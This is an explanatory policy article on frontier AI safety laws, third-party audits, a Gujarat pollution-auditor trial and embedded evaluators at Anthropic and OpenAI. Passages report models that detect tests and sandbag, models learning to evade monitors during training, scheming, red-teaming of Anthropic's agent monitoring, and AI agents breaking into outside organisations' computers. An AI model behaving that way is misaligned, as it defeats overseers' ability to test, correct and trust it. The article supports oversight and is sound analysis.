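New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act overlap considerably. Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how they can comply with the AI Act. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

| Law | Which developers | When it applies | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
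|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | 1 January 2026 | Not compulsory, but developers must disclose third parties' part in risk assessment | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 1 January 2027 | As in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Annual independent audit | Similar to California's |
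| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Above 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Outside evaluators for new frontier models, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Fines can be much larger in the EU. A company with a yearly turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million there, against $1 million for a single violation in California. The EU also sets higher expectations for who evaluates a developer's models and under what conditions. The Code recommends that evaluators have at least 20 business days with a model before release and, where security permits, access to versions with few safeguards. A developer should bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model and at least every six months for its most capable ones, but it need not do so for a new model that counts as similarly safe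 to, or safer than, one already assessed.

Europeans may still see less of this material than Californians. A signatory sends its framework and model reports to the European AI Office, the EU body that enforces these rules, and has to publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk. This protects sensitive details, and an expert regulator may notice a breach that the public would miss. But outsiders often can't compare the company's promise with its conduct, so they have to trust the regulator to act.

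New York's law largely follows California's, but it requires a more detailed framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than California's 15 days. Illinois has the same 72-hour limit and is the only one of the three states to require an audit. From 2028, large developers there must hire an independent third-party auditor every year to check whether they have written, published and followed their frameworks and produced the required transparency reports. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

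The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, but it can require confidentiality and show documents only at its own offices. The auditor's report must explain any material departures from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to make a redacted version public, along with a summary. It must keep the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, so an investigator could later see what the developer had redacted.

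METR notes that the Illinois audit checks procedure, not safety. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed a weak framework perfectly. The audit would still serve the law's purpose, which is to find out whether a company did what it said, but readers will learn little about the model from a clean report. The law also arrives late, since until 2028 no American state will require an outside body to check whether a developer is following its framework.

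Two California bills introduced in 2025 sought to regulate AI auditors. State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and its original version gave developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits over harm. That would have rewarded companies for submitting to checks, but a lenient certifier could have given them legal protection without checking rigorously. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill set a computing threshold or an annual audit duty like those in Illinois, and METR's July 2026 comparison of laws included neither bill.

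### When a broken promise deceives customers

Older laws can also apply to a company's public statements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. It must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead people acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

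The FTC has used this power for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Like safety frameworks, most of these policies promised more than anyone had required. In 2014 the FTC settled with Snapchat, which had told users that their messages would disappear although recipients had simple ways to save them. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this sort, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2012 it settled a case over Facebook's promises about users' control of their data, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the resulting order.

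A smaller case is closer to the argument about Anthropic's revised policy. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, promised not to share customers' personal information, but later rewrote its privacy policy to allow sharing and applied the new terms to customers who had signed up under the old ones. The FTC objected in 2004, and the company agreed to stop and to give up the $4,608 it had earned by renting out the data. So even a company with the right to amend its policy can't always escape its promises to people who have already relied on them. But Gateway's customers had provided their data in reliance on a specific promise, and it would be harder to show that ChatGPT or Claude subscribers had paid because of a clause about pausing training.

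The type of statement also matters. "We test every model for biological risk before release" describes what the company does, and it is false if the company skipped the test. "We will spend a fifth of our computing power on safety" is a claim about the future. If the company meant it but later changed its mind, the statement wasn't false when made, though the company may mislead people if it keeps advertising the abandoned promise. Broad claims such as "we put safety first" are usually too vague to prove wrong.

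State law can allow more people to sue. In 2002 California's highest court allowed a campaigner, Marc Kasky, to proceed with a lawsuit against Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court treated the statements as commercial speech, which has weaker constitutional protection than political speech, even though Nike had made some of them in letters to newspapers and universities. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. In 2004 California voters narrowed the law so that private people can sue only if they lost money or property because of the deception. The state's attorney general can still sue without showing such a loss.

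These laws cover companies and promises that the frontier AI statutes leave out, but someone has to learn that a statement is false before the laws can be enforced. SB 53 makes enforcement easier for the attorney general because it directly bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not they would influence a purchase.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, particularly for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and to make sure that the models don't break into computer systems. An internal team and an "independent external auditor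 or evaluator" are each to check that these controls work. An independent committee of the board is to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

On paper this is more demanding than much of what the companies promised President Biden in 2023. It covers both how a model performs on tests and whether the company's controls are working, and it makes named groups responsible for acting on the findings. But the outside auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the public what the auditor found. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. A company could claim to have kept its promise whether it gave a respected assessor full access or hired a friendly one for two weeks.

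Nobody can enforce the Accord itself, because it creates no regulator, deadline or penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". In keeping with the administration's general approach, an executive order in June had set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to new models and expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing, MeriTalk reports.

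The signatures may still have some legal effect. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC or a state could treat the statement as deceptive. And if a company wrote the Accord's terms into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could fine it for failing to follow them. Writing the terms into that framework is better evidence of a company's sincerity than signing the Accord. The Accord itself says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and a bill that would do some of this was already before Congress.

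### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 23 July. Like SB 53, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. It defines a large developer as having revenue above $50 million and having spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It would therefore cover a company that had spent heavily on a dangerous model but not yet earned much from it, a company that California's revenue test could miss.

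The bill would be stricter than SB 53 in several ways. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not satisfy the law by promising very little. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they had complied with their frameworks. The maximum penalty would be $1 million, as in SB 53, but each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a 90-day breach could cost $90 million.

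Companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The Illinois audit does not require that judgment. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk. This leaves a lot of room for argument, but it does require someone outside the company to reach a view on safety. At least every six months, the assessor would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials had seen it.

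The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and someone who did so wilfully could go to prison. The three state laws that METR compared deal mainly with what a company has promised and disclosed, and none of them depends on a power like this.

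The federal bill is weaker than California's law, SB 53, in one respect. Its transparency section bans false statements by developers only in the report that accompanies a new model, and only if the developer knew the statement was inaccurate or gave a false impression. SB 53 covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them. A misleading blog post about a company's safety work could therefore violate SB 53 but not this part of the federal bill.

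That difference matters because the bill, as introduced, would override state law. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at, so existing laws may not survive despite the word "new". States could still apply general laws that don't single out AI developers, which should include ordinary consumer protection law. State attorneys general could also choose to receive reports under the federal Act and sue to enforce it.

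Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the bill would set a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of state rules. The technology trade group CCIA makes the same case, estimating that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, not only those on frontier safety. The three state frontier safety laws share their thresholds and most of their duties, so a developer could currently meet all three by following the strictest version of each rule. The argument for a national standard would be stronger if many more states passed conflicting laws.

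Opponents come from both parties. In June, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, calling federal preemption (the overriding of state law) a "non-starter". MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported that the labour federation AFL-CIO and the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to an earlier draft. The campaign group argued that state lawmakers had protected the public while Congress stalled. A letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states warned that technology companies would use a preemption clause in court to strike down state measures.

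One of the signatories was Doug Fiefia, a Republican whose bill in Utah would have required large developers to publish safety plans. The bill cleared a state House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The administration has also acted through the FTC, which in July 2026 sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation can override conflicting state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency lacks the authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

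AVERI, an institute that campaigns for AI audits, takes a position between the two sides. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, it called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked that state laws stay in place until their federal replacements are ready. The bill would give large developers a year after enactment to publish a framework and arrange their first audit, and longer to hire a licensed verification organisation if none existed. If the clause overriding state law took effect immediately, companies could spend much of that time without an enforceable framework.

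Supporters of binding promises have good reason to want the federal audits and emergency powers, but they would give up a safeguard if they accepted a ceiling on state law in return. The leaders of a single federal agency can lose interest or come to share the industry's priorities, and under a ceiling no state could then make up for it with stricter rules. A federal floor, which lets states go further, avoids that problem but leaves companies with more than one set of rules.

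Since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, the dispute has moved towards a federal floor, which would override weaker state laws and keep more protective ones. Trahan published an outline for one on 19 November, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her new version would also add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help to build their successors with little human involvement. Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, opposes a federal ceiling on state protections and is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

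At the start of December 2026 the FRONTIER Act was still a bill. The House had referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan had not released the full text of her revision by the end of November. If Congress does not pass the Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto whatever the new Congress passes.

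## What does a third-party audit check, and how far can it be trusted?

A law can require a company to hire an auditor, as Illinois's will from 2028, without specifying how certain the auditor must be of the findings. "Audit" can mean anything from three weeks of testing a chatbot to years of oversight inside a company. Brundage and colleagues use the word only for a rigorous outside check of a developer's claims and practices, based on non-public information. In January 2026 they wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist, although they counted a few recent reviews as early examples of its lowest level.

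### Testing a model, checking a claim, auditing a company

Suppose a developer announces that its new model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. An outside laboratory could evaluate the model by giving it virology problems and scoring the answers. It could also verify a particular statement, such as that the company ran a certain test on the version it later released. An auditor may do both, but also has to find out how the company got from the test result to the decision to release. The auditor would ask who judged that the score was low enough, whether that person could have stopped the launch, and whether staff are already using a stronger version that the public has never seen.

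Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk. People may misuse a model, or a model may do harm that nobody intended, such as deleting important files. Someone may steal a company's models or data. And interacting with a model may harm users, for example by making them emotionally dependent on it. California's SB 53 doesn't deal with emotional dependence, so an auditor who checked only for compliance with that law would miss it.

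The group also insists that auditors examine the company as a whole. An auditor who assesses one part correctly can still misjudge the overall danger, a mistake the group calls an abstraction error. An auditor might test a company's best-known product thoroughly while its engineers use an unreleased model with fewer restrictions. The company might loosen a filter or connect the model to new tools a week after the tests. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still do harm as part of a program that chains many steps together. Or the company might protect its public service well but its model weights badly.

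Auditors therefore need to look at computing hardware and management as well as models. If a company can't account for how it used its chips, it may have trained a model it hasn't disclosed, or it may not know what its staff are doing. Interviews may reveal a habit of cutting corners that wouldn't appear in policy documents. As of December 2025, the group knew of no outside assessment that had explicitly examined a frontier developer's safety culture.

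### Four levels of confidence

A high AI Assurance Level (AAL) doesn't mean that a company is safe, because an auditor at the highest level could conclude with great confidence that the company's safeguards are poor. The costs in this table are loose estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, used from outside; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says about itself |
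| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; anything else the auditor asks for | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
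| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Records that reveal tampering; facilities inspected at short notice; findings of several independent teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat |

At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and obvious mismatches between a company's policy and its paperwork, but can't tell whether staff follow the paperwork. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A fourth week of testing, or a more skilled team, might have found some. An AAL-2 auditor works mainly from direct evidence and can catch negligence, basic security failures and test results chosen because they look good, but a company that set out to deceive the auditor could probably still do so.

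At AAL-3, auditors can examine everything the company does and watch major decisions as they happen, so most concealment should fail. But the group thinks a sceptic who expected the company to exploit every opening would still not rely on the findings when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant to satisfy that sceptic. The idea comes partly from arms control, and the group suggests that the United States and China may one day need such audits to verify an agreement on AI safety.

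Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. A leader might be a company that had, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best then available. They chose these levels partly because assessors had already worked at AAL-1, and they forecast that AAL-2 would be feasible by early to mid-2026 if people invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible with current technology. They ask more of the leaders because people understand the newest capabilities least, and because at AAL-2 auditors no longer rely mainly on what a company says about itself. An AAL-2 audit might cost about as much as California's maximum fine for one violation, so cost should not be a serious obstacle for a company with billions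 in revenue.

AAL-2 still has a weakness as a way for a company to bind itself, because its auditors assume that the company isn't trying to deceive them. That assumption is reasonable if the danger is carelessness, but a company that breaks a costly promise because a rival is about to launch may be doing so deliberately. An AAL-2 audit would make such a breach harder to hide, since managers would have to keep it out of the sampled logs and get staff in several departments to give the same false account. The audit therefore raises the chance of exposure in the first section's arithmetic, though probably by less for a deliberate breach than for a careless one.

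Audit findings also go out of date. Developers change their systems constantly, sometimes without announcing it, and a small change to a filter can invalidate a finding about misuse. A company would therefore be misusing an old audit if it cited it to advertise a newer model. The group wants auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to withdraw or downgrade the finding when those conditions change.

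### One claim at each level

Suppose a company states, "We tested this model before any of our staff used it." The claim matters because staff may give a new model access to the company's own code and systems long before customers see it. To check the claim, an auditor has to establish which version the company tested, what the tests were, when they finished and when staff first used the model for work.

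An AAL-1 auditor would have a written statement from the company, a summary of the tests and a connection to the model. She could run her own tests and interview the head of the safety team. If the model easily completed a hacking task that, according to the summary, it had failed, she would have found a serious problem. But she would have only the company's word for the dates. She could conclude at most that nothing she saw contradicted the claim.

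At AAL-2 she could ask for samples of the test logs, records of computing use and the checklist that managers completed before they opened the model to staff. She could repeat some of the tests and use statistical signatures to confirm that the company had tested the version it was using. She would also interview engineers outside the safety team, and one might mention having used the model a week before the tests ended. If everything matched, she could report that the evidence supported the claim for this model. She couldn't vouch for models outside her sample or rule out that someone had altered the logs.

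An AAL-3 team would already have been monitoring the company when the model finished training. By tracking the company's computing power, the team could list every large model, see when each went into internal use and read what managers wrote about the tests. It could then report whether every model above an agreed size had been tested before use, but that finding would be reliable only if no one had tampered with the monitoring. At AAL-4, auditors would use equipment designed to reveal tampering, several independent teams would check the records, and informants could earn a reward for reporting hidden computing power. These measures should expose even a fairly small secret project.

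The company could pass at every level with a useless test, because the claim covers only whether and when it ran one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own methods and measures, and to widen an audit when they find something worrying. They also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions if a company refuses access without good reason.

### What developers have in mind

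The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's own work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. They can examine a model with their own methods, including attempts to break its safeguards. They can also supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks, though in that role they help the company more than they check it.

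The Frontier Model Forum recommends assessments only "where appropriate", and says developers should share the minimum information an assessor needs. It also allows a company's own employees to do open-ended testing if they are sufficiently independent of the teams whose work they test. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit departments too close to the company to reassure outsiders. The Forum's document expressly excludes broader AI auditing and checks on legal compliance, however, so the two documents aren't really rival plans.

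Some of the industry's caution is sensible. A model's answers vary between runs, so a test is hard to repeat exactly, and a full repetition may require secrets or equipment that a company can't safely share. The Frontier Model Forum also concedes that a reviewer who sees only documents learns how the safeguards are supposed to work, not how they perform under stress, which is a good argument for letting reviewers see more than documents.

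OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gave outside groups early versions of GPT-5 before release, some with fewer safeguards. It let several groups read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working towards an answer. Before publishing the weights of another model, gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be dangerous to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders could have repeated that work, so OpenAI asked outside groups to criticise its methods instead. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

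OpenAI also asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on a version of GPT-5 that would answer any request, and to judge how much it would help a novice. These checks are useful scrutiny of the models, and the gpt-oss reviewers could also examine the company's reasoning. But an outsider couldn't learn from any of them whether OpenAI's staff had used a model before the company tested it.

The company also controls what its assessors publish. In contract extracts that OpenAI released, assessors must submit their work for "review and approval in writing" before publishing it. OpenAI says it reviews the work for confidentiality and accuracy, but the extracts don't limit its grounds for refusal. Brundage and colleagues would also let a company correct factual errors and protect its secrets, but they would have the auditor confirm that any public summary was fair and send disputes over redactions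 to an arbitrator. That would make it much harder for a company to withhold a finding because it was embarrassing.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. That rules out paying for a favorable result, but an assessor who hopes to test the next model still has a reason to soften its criticism. Declining payment doesn't entirely remove that incentive, because the developer also decides who gets access.

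Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit, and require other team members to declare any they hold. People who moved between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before working on that developer's audits. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. AI auditors would struggle to stay under such a limit, because a firm with equal-sized clients would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and several firms would be competing for a small number of frontier developers.

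The group also wants to find other ways to fund audits, such as payments from insurers or business customers, an industry levy, or a fund run by a regulator. Insurers look promising because they lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk. The group found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and didn't choose between them, although its AAL-3 rules would stop developers from paying their auditors. Several members work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. They have less to gain from strict rules on their own independence, which makes that part of the proposal more credible.

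### An experiment with pollution auditors

Some of the best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and take measurements. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing a false report. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

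*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers put about half of a sample of 473 plants, chosen at random, under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers', and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

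Near the end of the trial, engineers also made surprise visits to some of the plants audited under the old system and found that 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For particulates, the fine matter in smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had put 73% of the particulate readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where the engineers found only 19%, which indicates that the false readings were deliberate.

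Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come from the new system attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued. Auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers.

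Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of it, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also explain part of the average difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think that the extreme readings were genuine.

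Gujarat made random assignment of auditors compulsory in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, and neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials have any say. The plants still pay, but at a fixed price. So it may be acceptable for a company to pay for its own audit if it can't choose the auditor or change the fee. The trial doesn't prove this, since its auditors' pay came from money the researchers had raised.

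### From factories to AI companies

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries. They also changed several rules at once and can't say how much each contributed. Auditors reported noticeably higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that it helped, but the researchers introduced it at the same time for every plant under the new rules. They think the changes depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a better report, and if plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still get work. An AI developer that paid into a central fund but still chose its auditor shouldn't expect Gujarat's results.

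The most important lesson for AI probably comes from how the firms that worked under both systems behaved. An auditor's good reputation is less reassuring if the developer chose that auditor and can drop it next year. Gujarat's old rules included certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence, which resemble some of the safeguards that people now propose for AI auditors. These rules didn't prevent widespread false reporting while the plants hired their own auditors.

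Random assignment would be harder for AI. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked in the sample, all certified for the same job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations have only a few hundred people working full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, and many of those organisations concentrate on one kind of risk. A lottery might send experts on deceptive behaviour to assess biological weapons risks. It would make more sense for an independent body to choose a suitable lead auditor without the developer's input. The lead auditor could then hire specialists.

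The Gujarat engineers could also compare each reading with a fixed limit, which for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. AI auditors have no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to use in the same way. Two honest teams may disagree about the same model because one is better at drawing out its abilities. If auditors earned more for agreeing with a second team, they might stick to standard tests and stop looking for unusual problems. Repeat checks would work better on factual questions, such as which version a company tested and when. Brundage and colleagues propose an official body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. They suggest that it could have a second auditor redo some audits with the same access.

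A model may also recognise that it is being tested and change its own behaviour. In the factory audits, it was the managers who knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day. OpenAI says that some assessors used chain-of-thought access to look for sandbagging, in which a model that detects a test deliberately hides what it can do. A surprise test by a second team wouldn't solve this if the model recognised that test too. Auditors could examine the model's internal workings, as they would at AAL-2, or compare its test results with records of its ordinary use, which are the closest equivalent to an unannounced emissions check.

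Finally, Gujarat's plants had reason to fear an honest report. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants that later submitted audits. 3ie, a development research organisation that helped to fund the trial, adds that courts were already monitoring pollution control in Gujarat, and that industry and auditors broadly agreed the old system wasn't working. A plant could also face closure for failing to submit an audit. American AI developers, by contrast, can still refuse a full audit or stop inviting an auditor whose findings they dislike. Until the law changes that, a developer could bind itself by signing a multi-year contract that lets an outside body choose the auditor and guarantees access even after a bad report.

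## What have embedded evaluators been allowed to see and publish?

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release, when training was finished and the developer's staff might already be using it. METR argued in January 2025 that testing at this point is not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous before release. A tester who sees only the release version won't find out if the model misbehaves while staff are using it.

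Tests of the finished model can also fail to show what it learned in training. If a developer penalises a model each time a monitor catches it cheating on a programming task, the model may learn not to cheat or only to avoid being caught, and it could pass the final tests either way. Records from the training run might show which it learned. Apollo Research (2026), which studies whether AI systems deceive the people who run them, argued in May that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings, because models can increasingly tell a test from real use.

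Apollo Research also argues that outsiders should assess training runs. It concedes that a developer knows far more about its own runs than any outsider could learn. But working out how a model came to scheme (pursue hidden aims against its developer's wishes) probably takes different skills from building one. An outside body could gather people with those skills and spread their work over several developers, if such assessments become normal practice. It could also read sensitive records and publish only its conclusion, which would make the developer's claim more believable without revealing secrets. Most later arguments have been about how much of the evidence should stay hidden in this way.

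Outsiders had been given some access of this kind before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. Around the same time, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about AI that automates research, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." One of its objections was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its size, questions and framing. But all this work relied on short visits or on what the company had chosen to write down.

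### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". That summer, AI agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into outside organisations' computers. The first step of his plan was to use embedded evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says they would have access comparable to an employee's, letting them watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. Amodei said they should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control" and named METR as a suitable candidate.

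Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same. A few days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. It added that the company and the assessor should agree on scope and access before testing, and that the company should be able to protect sensitive information. These conditions are reasonable, but they leave a developer considerable discretion. If the company narrows the questions beforehand, an assessor can learn little even with full control of its findings.

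That month, the evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. They also argued that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. The White House Accord of 29 September didn't settle any of these points.

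### The negotiations over publication

Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted more control than they had promised, and as late as 5 October were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of the sources said Anthropic had changed its position in talks with some evaluators by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

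The evidence for the companies' original demands comes from unnamed people, who may have had a stake in the outcome. Still, neither company's reply rules out that it asked some evaluators for control. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

The companies feared that evaluators would carry their secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and forbidding anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Being watched would make it hard for evaluators to talk with employees in confidence. The ban on working at two companies would weaken Apollo's case for outside assessment, which depends partly on a small number of specialists working across the industry.

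Material could also leak without any disloyalty if someone stole it from the evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in its August update. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that neither group obtained anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Developers have good reason to ask how an evaluator will store details of their unreleased models.

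The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR published its own proposals. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. METR accepts that a developer may remove confidential information, but it wants the right to disclose that this has happened and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

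### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters reported that the team's six members have desks, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend.

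The team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (the design of the neural network). According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally aims to share details after an internal review if the question is important enough. The team also works separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers with other projects at Anthropic can't see its material.

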